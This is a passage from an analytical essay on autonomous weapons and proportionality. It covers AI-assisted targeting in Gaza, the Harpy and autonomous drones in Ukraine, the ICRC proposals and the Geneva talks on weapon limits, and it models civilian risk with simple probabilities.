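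A targeting process that follows a permissive civilian casualty limit still responds to human reasons, those of the commanders who set the limit. When the leadership lowered the limit for many low-ranking fighters from 20 to ten, officers needed special permission for strikes they could previously have approved alone. A process that changed with its orders could therefore meet the original definition of tracking fairly well. If it has to track normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp argues, it fails whenever the limit allows more deaths than the military advantage justifies.

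The limits also applied to each strike separately. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that examining the legality of single attacks reveals almost nothing about the overall result once software produces targets by the thousand. A thousand strikes with a limit of 20 civilians each could kill 20,000 without any officer exceeding the limit. Kingsley reports that the military briefly limited the daily total as well. An order of 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Officials described this cap as a precaution, and the military removed it two days later.

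Ben Daniel also blames AI for making killing on this scale possible, since greater precision in each strike can be used to justify many more strikes. But in a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF said that "if anything" the tools had minimised collateral damage and made the process more accurate. A tool could reduce the deaths per strike and still increase total deaths if it led to enough additional strikes. To know whether this happened, we would need to know how many strikes the army would have carried out without the tool.

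### What later investigations add

The army was still using the occupancy formula in 2025, according to two intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (June 2025). The army marked an area green if the software estimated that at most 20% of the population remained. In an area that 80% of residents had supposedly left, a house that usually held ten people was counted as holding two. One source said the part of Khan Younis where his unit operated was green although people clearly still lived there. When the army bombed one school, three times as many civilians died as it had estimated were there.

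Kingsley reports that by then American special operations officers had repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the formula's weaknesses, starting in November 2023, and Israeli Air Force analysts had asked for more drone surveillance. This bears on the tracing condition because people in and around the system understood its flaws, but according to internal assessments, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. The military also didn't usually count the dead after a strike, so officers could hardly learn how inaccurate the estimates were.

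Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, told +972 that relying on such imprecise statistics could violate the duty to take precautions. That duty applies even if the number of deaths is proportionate, so lawyers can assess a failure to check without agreeing on how many deaths are too many. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German news site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that went further and found that Lavender violates humanitarian law. Abraham and Szor note that a UN commission and leading human rights groups have described the campaign as genocide. That charge concerns an intent to destroy a group and is separate from whether any given strike was proportionate. Israel says it complies with international law.

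*NAZA* premiered in Venice in September 2026 and draws on testimony from 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. It adds witnesses but is not fully independent of the earlier reporting, because Abraham, who co-directed it, also wrote the Lavender investigation, and the directors say they had already published some of the testimony in articles. Kingsley's team is a better check on that reporting because it interviewed many more people and verified military orders with officers familiar with them.

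Zlochin (2026) argues in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties, and doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) reports that the military again disputed the allegations when the Guardian put the film online in December.

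Two teams of journalists described the reported limits and the occupancy formula in similar terms, so the evidence for both is now fairly strong. Far fewer witnesses described the 10% error rate and the 20-second checks, and we don't know how many units worked that way. Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, but its count does not separate civilians from fighters. Nobody outside the military can say how many people died because of a poor estimate and how many because of a high limit. The army's target files could help answer this, since +972's sources say they record how many civilians the army expected each strike to kill.

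## The Harpy and autonomous drones in Ukraine

Even the most hurried officer in Gaza approved strikes on a particular person or house. But some weapons find their targets only after launch, so nobody approves the particular object they attack, and often nobody sees it. Israel's Harpy, which works much like the hypothetical drone over the village clinic, has attacked radars this way for decades. In Ukraine, both sides have begun to try this with drones that use cameras to find targets.

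### The Harpy

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. A crew launches it from a container. It then flies to a programmed area and circles there, for hours if necessary. Its seeker picks up radar transmissions and compares them with a stored list of enemy radar types. When one matches, the Harpy dives at the source and explodes. If the radar goes silent during the dive, the weapon can pull up and resume circling.

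A matching signal is a good proxy for a lawful target, because civilians don't operate the radars that guide air-defence missiles, and engineers can leave the signals of airport and weather radars off the list. But the signal doesn't indicate whether civilians are near the antenna, and published descriptions of the Harpy mention no other sensor that could detect them. The Harpy would therefore dive at the radar whether or not civilians were nearby.

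The Harpy's users can therefore act on their concern for civilians only before launch, mainly by choosing where and when to send it. A commander who knows that the enemy keeps its radars on bare hills, far from any village, can launch the Harpy over those hills with little risk to civilians. Like the self-destructing C-RAM round, the weapon then serves a distal reason without detecting anything relevant to that reason.

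This works only while the radars stay on the hills, and the enemy can drive a mobile radar into a village. The enemy also influences when the Harpy attacks, because it dives only once a radar is transmitting. A crew can keep its radar off for hours, as the crew in the village did.

A related Israeli weapon, the Harop, carries a camera and a data link. If the link works, an operator can look at the target late in the attack, check who is nearby, and call off the dive.

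### Guidance in the last stage of flight

In Ukraine, the radio link between an attack drone and its pilot often fails. The pilot typically steers by watching video from the drone's camera, and both armies jam the signals that carry the video and the commands. The signal also weakens as the drone descends behind trees and buildings, so pilots tend to lose the video shortly before impact.

Developers have responded with software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software tracks it from one image to the next, and the drone steers into it even if it loses its link to the pilot. Euromaidan Press's *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1583* describes a new Ukrainian AI defence centre as steering drones onto targets in their final seconds of flight.

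In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes a trial of AI-guided drones by seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. The ministry reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year, and says that a human still decides whether to strike.

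The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers similarly describe their Tyuvik drone as striking by itself after an operator has determined the target. Ukraine also has an interceptor for attack drones that automates 95% of the process, but an operator still selects the target and gives the command to strike, according to hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds*.

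These weapons are semi-autonomous because a person has selected the particular target. The classification is less clear when software has to find the target after the link fails. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports that this happened in a Ukrainian attack on Russian aircraft. Whether a person selected each aircraft would depend on how far the attack had progressed when the signal dropped.

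### The test near Bakhmut

The report that Ukrainian drones chose and killed people by themselves comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. In June 2026, he told New Scientist about a test done roughly two years earlier. Ars Technica and many other outlets then covered the story.

SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) summarises the interview. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres, for about ten minutes, to a programmed area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software found and attacked targets. Nobody had a link to the drones or could see their video. "Everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead", Kokhanovskyy said. Afterwards, pilots flew other drones over the area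 and concluded that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

The evidence for the strikes is weak. No footage shows them, and the defence ministry did not comment. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* adds that a military unit ran the test and that Kokhanovskyy was not there. He also has a commercial interest in autonomy, and companies in this business sometimes exaggerate. The Russian company Kronshtadt had promoted drone swarms since 2021, but in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026), a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, found no public evidence that anyone had used them in combat.

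Kokhanovskyy's account is still plausible. He described a single test with modest results and said his side had never adopted the method more widely. He also had some reason to keep quiet, since Ukraine's current rules require a person to verify a target before any strike. He told New Scientist he would love to work without that restriction, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that officials at the same event described talks with companies about relaxing the rule.

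### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, all civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had flown without human control. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) says experts believed these were the first deaths that Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

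The drone does not seem to have selected the three people as targets. According to The Insider's summary of the Times report, operators directed it to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to choose a target. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before it reached the tanks.

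The three people therefore died in a failed attack on the station. Their deaths count as collateral damage only if the station was a lawful military target, for example because it supplied the army. The reports do not establish that. If the drone had reached the tanks, the burning gas might have killed more people.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous, listed in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), is much better than for Bakhmut, although it comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six to which this one belonged transmitted no radio signals. Inside the wreckage, investigators found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was unencrypted and contained pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that showed what kinds of objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed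 from photographs that the computers were its products. However, the wreckage that reporters saw and photographed came from other drones, and the Times article does not show the one that killed the three people.

Other evidence suggests that Russia uses such weapons. Bondar had concluded in April that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer but none of the parts an operator would need to control them. In combat, the drones seemed to select targets independently and to use painted markings to stay together.

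Ukraine is running similar trials. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said its forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

### If a civilian had entered the area

The "if it were otherwise" test asks how each weapon would have behaved if a civilian had walked up to the target after launch. The published descriptions suggest these answers:

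| Weapon | What people choose | What the weapon responds to | Effect of a civilian's arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with last-stage guidance | A particular vehicle | The vehicle's appearance | The pilot can turn the drone away while the link works |
| Harpy | An area, a time and types of radar | A matching radar signal | None |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | A petrol station and a type of object | Terrain and the appearance of a tank | None that anyone has reported |
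| Bakhmut drones | An area | Whatever the software classes as a target | The drones might attack the civilian |

If we take Kokhanovskyy literally, the Bakhmut drones are the worst of the four, because a civilian who arrived would have become another target. He may have overstated what the software could do, and he did not explain how it distinguished a person from a tree or a soldier from a farmer.

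The time since a person last looked matters as well. Suppose that civilians reach a place independently of each other, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The probability that at least one arrives within *t* hours of the last check is

*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>

A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds. If one civilian arrives per hour on average, the probability that at least one arrives in that time is about 0.7%. It would be 15% over the ten-minute flight at Bakhmut, even if somebody had checked the area at launch, and 86% over the two hours between the scout's report and the strike in the village. Last-stage guidance therefore carries much less risk than a long search that a civilian will arrive before the strike, even if the software itself ignores people.

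A long delay can be acceptable if civilians rarely enter the area. If the unit at Bakhmut had good evidence that no civilians remained in its chosen area, choosing that area may have been enough to protect civilians, as with a Harpy over bare hills. The reports do not mention whether anyone checked. At the petrol station, the operators could expect people to be nearby whenever the drone arrived.

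*AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". It argues that law based on individual intent cannot deal with such cases, and calls for a new treaty. This is a problem for criminal courts, where a conviction generally requires proof of intent. But proportionality depends on the harm that attackers could expect, not on what they intended, and people who send an explosive drone to a city petrol station can foresee harm without knowing which tank the software will pick.

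Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, which would make it difficult to investigate an attack or hold anyone responsible. There was no footage at Bakhmut. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had more evidence to examine because some drones failed to explode and the computer was not encrypted.

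### The military case for autonomy

Bondar attributes Russia's move towards autonomy to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and very heavy equipment losses. A drone that needs no signal can keep flying where a remotely piloted one would crash or miss its target.

Autonomy can also reduce the number of pilots needed. A piloted attack drone needs a pilot for its whole flight, so flying ten at once takes ten pilots. The ten quadcopters at Bakhmut needed no pilots after launch. Trained people are scarce, and Bondar reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, but the hardware for autonomy is cheap enough to put in an expendable drone.

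McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely. The Small Wars Journal article predicts a similar pressure, because commanders may come to see removing people from the decision as a practical necessity before anyone has formally approved it.

Jamming does not by itself justify letting software select the target, because last-stage guidance already lets a drone finish an attack after the link fails. Ukrainian forces also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag. The argument for full autonomy is stronger where a pilot cannot see the target, such as far behind the front or when the target has moved during a long flight. The shortage of pilots is also a stronger reason than jamming,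 since last-stage guidance still requires somebody to fly the drone most of the way.

We know little about how well drones work when they select their own targets. One academic told New Scientist that the Bakhmut test must have shown that keeping humans involved was more effective. The unit may not have repeated the test for that reason, or because of Ukraine's rules.

### Could better recognition spare civilians?

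Supporters of autonomy can also argue that it would protect civilians. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* quotes a developer, Azhnyuk, who thinks a computer-guided system "can be more perceptive" than a human and see a target sooner. Azhnyuk was discussing drones that intercept other drones, but the argument also applies to ground attacks. Onboard software receives the camera's full picture even when jamming disrupts the pilot's video. If the software recognised a child beside a truck in the last two seconds, it could steer the drone away before a pilot had reacted.

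This would be a real improvement over the Harpy, and autonomy doesn't prevent it, but developers have to want it. A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how they might design such software without it. Anthropic, an American AI company, found that a group of developers in Russia, probably freelancers, had used its models to write code for a swarm of explosive drones. The software could select targets and detonate the drones without a human. The group trained its image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage, with targets divided into "enemy" and "friendly". The possible targets included a "person" class, but Anthropic's description mentions no class for civilians. The group tested parts of the system on circuit boards and in simulation. Anthropic banned the group's accounts.

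Even a classifier with a civilian class would make mistakes. If it recognised each visible civilian 90% of the time, it would miss a person standing alone in one attack out of ten. It would miss everyone in a group of three only once in a thousand attacks if its errors were independent, but smoke or dusk can hide all three at once. Engineers can make the software abort at the slightest sign of a civilian, but it will then also abort many attacks when no civilian is there. They have to decide how many attacks to give up to save one civilian life, which is already close to a judgement of proportionality.

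The software can also recognize only people who are visible to the camera. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the victims in Zaporizhzhia were sheltering, so it is doubtful that better recognition would have saved them. The drone exploded because it failed to clear a building, and it might have hit the building even if its software had already rejected the attack on the tanks.

### Why recognising a civilian is not weighing harm

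A drone whose software recognised every civilian perfectly could count the people an attack endangered, but that count would not establish whether the military advantage justified endangering them.

From above, a missile launcher that is about to fire at a city can look identical to one of the same model that its crew has abandoned because the electronics are beyond repair. If three farm workers are near each launcher, destroying the first might save dozens of lives and could justify the risk to the workers, while destroying the second would gain almost nothing. Software that has only the picture must treat both launchers alike, so it will either attack the useless one or spare the one that is about to fire.

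Better recognition makes the count of civilians at risk more accurate, but it does not help anyone set *N*, the largest number of civilian deaths the attack could justify. *N* depends on the enemy's plans, the state of the launcher and the rest of the campaign.

Designers could avoid the comparison by having the drone abort whenever it recognises a civilian within the blast radius. This seems a good rule for minor targets. Destroying one lorry can rarely justify a civilian death, so *N* is close to zero and the drone would seldom abort a lawful attack. Many small drones attack such targets, and their small warheads endanger fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb. A drone with this rule would have been far safer for civilians than the ones Kokhanovskyy described.

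The rule works less well for valuable targets. It would spare the launcher that was about to fire at the city, and an enemy who learned of the rule could protect equipment by parking it among civilians. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but some armed groups do it.

A commander could instead set *N* for each type of target before launch, as Zając proposes, and let the drone count the civilians. But the commander might set a high *N* for launchers because the enemy is firing them at a city, and the crew of this launcher might abandon it while the drone is in the air. Headquarters could correct *N* by radio, but armies want autonomous drones largely for places where radio does not work.

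## Limits on place, time and target set before launch

If headquarters can't correct a drone's instructions after launch, a commander can still choose a mission that is unlikely to need corrections. Before launch, the commander limits the weapon to a place, time and set of targets for which they judge that every possible strike would be proportionate. The weapon then only has to stay within those limits, without weighing civilian harm against military advantage. C-RAM's engagement zones and a Harpy over bare hills both work roughly this way. The Red Cross and many governments want a treaty that makes such limits compulsory.

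### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC has called for binding rules since 2021. It currently proposes two bans and a set of restrictions. One ban covers unpredictable weapons, whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do. Likely examples are weapons whose software keeps learning after activation, and some swarms. The other ban covers autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly.

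Any other autonomous weapon would have to:

- attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars
- operate for a limited time and within a limited area
- carry out only a limited number of attacks
- operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- remain, as far as feasible, under the supervision of someone who can intervene and switch it off in time, or else destroy or disable itself.

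Most armed forces already follow similar restrictions. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or barriers keep them out, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons. Armies have used landmines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons, far less carefully. The ICRC warns that swarms, the use of AI in targeting, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions could weaken the limits that armed forces now typically follow.

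### How the limits stand in for proportionality

Most of the protection against disproportionate attacks comes from the requirement that civilians be absent. If an attack will almost certainly harm no civilians, nearly any real military advantage justifies it, so nobody has to decide whether a headquarters is worth 50 civilian lives or 500. The other restrictions mainly help keep the commander's assessment true until the weapon strikes.

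| Limit | What it lets the commander assume | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Objects military by nature | Destroying the target will bring some advantage | The crew has abandoned the target, or the operation it threatened is over |
| Short duration | The last check is still accurate | The situation changes faster than the limit allows for |
| Small area | Somebody has inspected all of it | People enter it or were hidden |
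| Few attacks | Total harm stays small | One attack kills too many people |
| No civilians present | Expected harm is close to zero | Civilians arrive or come out of shelter |
| Supervision | Somebody will notice a change | The link fails, or there is no time to act |

The restriction to objects that are military by nature mostly addresses distinction. In the ICRC's example, a weapon that attacks ordinary lorries because enemy soldiers have been using them might also strike similar lorries full of fleeing civilians.

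The same restriction helps with proportionality because a tank's military value usually changes less than a lorry's. It also excludes many targets whose destruction would harm civilians far away, such as a power station that supplies both a hospital and an army base.

In Gaza, a limit on deaths per strike did not cap total deaths. Limiting the number of attacks addresses that problem but does not limit the deaths from each attack. A weapon allowed to attack only once can still choose a tank in a crowded street.

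All the other limits depend on the ban on unpredictable weapons. A commander who doesn't know what will trigger a weapon cannot work out in advance whom it might harm, and the ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind.

The ICRC's case for banning autonomous weapons aimed at people rests mainly on concerns other than proportionality. A person can surrender or be wounded within seconds, which changes whether anyone may attack them. The ICRC also sees a risk that police forces would use such weapons and that armed groups would acquire or misuse them. The ban would help bystanders too, because fighters on foot often move among civilians, but it would not protect a farmer standing beside a tank that the weapon is targeting.

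The ICRC thinks bans work best when they are adopted before anyone has used the weapon, and cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. If the reported test near Bakhmut took place as its source described, it may be too late to ban autonomous weapons that target people before their first use.

### When civilians move

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has collected scenarios for testing such rules. Its *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous* (2026) describes realistic operations in the air, on land and at sea in which forces might use autonomous weapons, along with legal questions. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, UNIDIR ran four workshops with these scenarios for diplomats in Geneva between 31 August and 3 September. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) presents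 the compendium as a reference tool for governments working out their policies.

An invented case, not one of UNIDIR's, raises the same kind of question. A commander wants to stop enemy tanks from crossing a plain of 100 square kilometres at night. Its inhabitants left a week ago, and a reconnaissance flight at nine in the evening finds nobody. The commander launches ten drones, each able to strike once. They may attack only tanks, may not leave the plain, and will disable themselves at three in the morning. If tanks arrive at ten, these limits let the drones destroy them with little danger to civilians, and nobody has to put a number on what a tank is worth.

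At midnight, shells begin to fall on a town west of the plain. Two hundred people flee on foot and on tractors along the only road east, which a column of tanks is also using. A drone identifies a tank and dives into it while families are walking past. This attack is the drone's first, and it hits the right type of object, inside the area and before the deadline. It is within every limit in the drone's software but may still have caused disproportionate harm.

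The drone could enforce most of its limits by itself. It needed only a clock for the deadline, a counter for the number of attacks and a navigation system for the boundary, although jamming could disrupt navigation. But nothing on board checked for civilians. The commander had established at nine o'clock that none were present and assumed this would not change.

The model of civilian arrivals used for the drones in Ukraine can also include the size of the area. Suppose groups of civilians arrive at an average rate of *a* per square kilometre per hour, and then stay. If an area of *A* square kilometres was empty at launch, the probability that at least one group is there *t* hours later is

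*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*aAt*</sup>

If a group enters each square kilometre once every 1,000 hours on average, *a* is 0.001. *P* is then 45% for the whole plain over the six-hour mission, and 1% for ten square kilometres over one hour. The risk to civilians is lower than these figures, because a group may be far from any tank.

In the model, the limits fail when the estimate of *a* is too low. The commander would have estimated *a* from quiet weeks, but the shelling made a whole town move at once. If *a* rises a hundredfold, the chance that somebody has arrived is 63% even for the small, short mission. Fighting makes civilians flee, so the estimate is most likely to be wrong when the weapon is most likely to find a target.

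A supervisor with live video could have stopped the attack. A one-hour time limit would also have helped, because the commander would have had to inspect the plain again before each new launch. Either measure could have failed, since the supervisor might have lost the link and the families might have reached the road just after an inspection.

### Limits as a matter of engineering

Engineers of self-driving cars specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as dry motorways by day. In *Meaningful human control* (2023), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this idea to moral conditions. They propose four properties that engineers can build into a system to help it meet the tracking and tracing conditions. One is an explicit specification of the morally charged situations the system may handle, with some assurance that it stays within them.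 Another is that people should bear responsibility only in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the properties with automated vehicles and hiring software, so applying them to weapons is an inference. For the drones over the plain, the specification might read "tanks only, and no civilians within 200 metres". Writing this down is useful even if the drone cannot check both conditions, because the engineers can see which one lacks a sensor. They can then add a camera that recognises people, require an outside observer, or tell the commander that the drone will not notice anyone who arrives.

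Work on teams of people and drones concentrates on drones that observe. In *Meaningful human control of drones* (2022), Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues studied the design of a highly autonomous unarmed drone and the software that advises its operator. They take meaningful human control to mean that people can make the relevant decisions with enough freedom and enough understanding of the situation and the system. Such a drone could patrol the road to the plain and alert the operator when people set out. The operator would still need to be able to recall the armed drones or switch them off.

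### Limits as a commander's instructions

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Devitt proposes that commanders authorise a system's actions beforehand in an "advance control directive", because some operations happen too fast for a person to follow and others last too long for anyone to stay attentive. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record how doctors should treat them if they later become unable to decide.

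The main advantage of setting limits before launch is that people have time to consider them. A commander, a lawyer and an engineer could spend a day on the directive for the plain, whereas a supervisor might have ten seconds to stop a dive. The directive also helps with tracing if it names a person who understood the weapon's limits and accepted responsibility for them.

The medical comparison is imperfect, however, because patients accept the risk that their own instructions will turn out badly, while a commander's directive imposes that risk on strangers. Doctors and relatives at the bedside may also notice that a patient's situation is not the one the directive was written for. Nobody can do this for a weapon without a communications link, so its directive should probably expire much sooner than a patient's.

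Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that no single form of control suits every weapon. They use Sharkey's five-level scale, which runs from the most human control to the least. At the first level, a person deliberates about each target before any attack. At the second, a person chooses from targets that software suggests. At the third, software chooses a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person has only a short time to veto the software's choice. At the fifth, the machine attacks without human involvement.

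The level of human control a weapon needs depends on what it attacks, where it operates and how its software works. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the strictest control by default and let governments agree on exceptions. For example, governments could agree that a gun that intercepts missiles at sea needs only a person who can veto its shots. The drones over the plain would be much harder to justify, because the commander chose only a type of target and could not veto any attacks.

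This approach avoids making a naval gun as slow as a planned air strike. But the right level of human review can change during a mission, while a classification made before launch would stay the same. At nine o'clock the plain was almost as empty as the sea, but by half past midnight a person needed to examine every target there.

### What governments have agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for over a decade. In 2023, their expert group concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

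The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, was more detailed. It would have prohibited any use of a lethal autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States were also to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The suggested measures included restrictions on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, but the draft gave no figures for the last three. States were to confine the weapons to a defined perimeter, use them only against military objects, and make sure the system could not significantly change its own mission.

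By July 2026 the draft had dropped one of these measures, the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. It also contained no ban on weapons aimed at people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomes most of the July text, including its requirements for testing and predictability, but objects to the loss of the restriction. It proposes restoring the restriction and adding a ban on weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or that have a target profile representing people.

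The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister said that 128 countries had agreed to the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report formulates "a set of elements of an instrument" but does not create that instrument, as EJIL: Talk! explains. One element describes lethal autonomous weapons by what a system can do.

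According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair clarified that a weapon still falls under this description if people choose only a category of targets and the system decides which objects in it to attack. The drones over the plain would therefore count as autonomous even though they may attack only tanks. The case is different when the attackers have identified a particular formation themselves.

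Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded a narrow reading of the text. In its view, the references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of an attack. It also said that paragraph 36(d), on control, allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised. On this reading, a commander can exercise all the required control before launch. That is acceptable only if the facts do not change after the commander assesses them.

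Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, argues in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report does not fully reflect the progress of the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. Earlier in the year, Russia and the United States, among others, had opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough.

The review conference did not start those negotiations. On 20 November it decided that the experts should continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether the rules should be binding, according to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). In a statement the same day, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Two weeks later, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026),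 published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call to ban weapons aimed at people.

### The American directive

The 2023 text of US Directive 3000.09 also limits time and place. A weapon must complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. American experts were still debating the directive's definitions in July 2026.

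This wording leaves the choice of limits to the commander. The directive doesn't confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature or to places without civilians, and it doesn't ban weapons aimed at people. It relies instead on testing and on senior officials, who must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles are exempt from this review.

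The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while the December draft in Geneva called for judgement and control. A commander could arguably satisfy the directive by thinking carefully before launch. "Control" suggests that somebody can still influence the weapon after launch, although Türkiye's statement shows that governments can read the word more loosely. The six-hour mission over the plain could probably comply with both texts, since neither sets a maximum duration.

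### Are the limits too loose?

Critics can object that a rule requiring limits on time and area protects nobody if it sets no maximum figures. An army could declare a duration of three months and an area the size of a province, and say that it had limited both. Even strict figures would not make a limit safe everywhere, because a weapon active for an hour may endanger more civilians beside a market than in a desert.

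The history of landmines supports this objection. As the ICRC recounts, governments restricted mines in 1980 and soon found the restrictions inadequate. In 1996 they added requirements for fencing and monitoring, and limits on how long mines stay active. A year later, most of them concluded that these rules were inadequate for mines that a person triggers, and banned those mines.

The ICRC proposes banning some weapons and only restricting others. A drone that disables itself after six hours is much less dangerous than a mine that lies in a field for decades. Governments can agree on numerical limits for a weapon's design. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, for example, exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which detects a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself. Numerical limits on the place and length of a mission would be harder to agree on. Governments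 could instead require the commander to record when somebody last checked the area and how long the commander expected that check to remain valid. Investigators could then at least judge whether that expectation had been reasonable.

### Are they too tight?

Armies may find weapons under the strictest limits nearly useless, because much fighting happens in towns, where civilians are usually present. A weapon confined to empty places couldn't attack a missile launcher near civilians, even one about to fire at a city. A drone that aborts whenever it recognises a civilian has the same problem. Supervision is also hardest under heavy jamming, which is when armies most want autonomy.

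In a paper arguing for new rules, the ICRC (2026) replies that it wants to rule out only the least acceptable autonomous weapons. Clear rules would also spare developers costly redesigns. The position paper requires supervision only as far as it is feasible, with self-destruction as the alternative. Where an autonomous weapon is unsuitable, the army can use another weapon. The ICRC thinks existing law may already require this if a feasible alternative would let a person intervene or warn civilians.

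This reply is convincing for the ship's gun and the Harpy, which armies mostly use within such limits anyway. It is weaker for the launcher, because there may be no other weapon in range, and the limits would then prevent some attacks that a well-informed commander would rightly order. Whether losing those attacks is acceptable in return for a weapon that never has to judge proportionality depends on how often such cases arise and how often commanders would misjudge them.

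Tight limits also reduce the chance of finding a target. Suppose tanks appear on the plain at an average rate of one per 100 square kilometres per hour. A drone that patrols the whole plain for six hours would encounter six on average. A drone confined to ten square kilometres for an hour would have about a 10% chance of encountering any.

The commander could keep the larger area and inspect it more often. In the model with quiet weeks, the average number of unnoticed civilian groups on the plain is 0.3 over a six-hour mission with one inspection. If somebody inspects the plain every hour and suspends the mission whenever people are there, the average falls to 0.05. The drones could stay in the air for all six hours, provided they shut down if an hour passed without a fresh authorisation.

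Such a drone needs a radio link for only a few seconds an hour, which is much easier to maintain under jamming than a continuous video link. But somebody must be able to see the whole plain every hour, including at night and possibly over enemy territory, and an army that can do this could often choose the targets itself.
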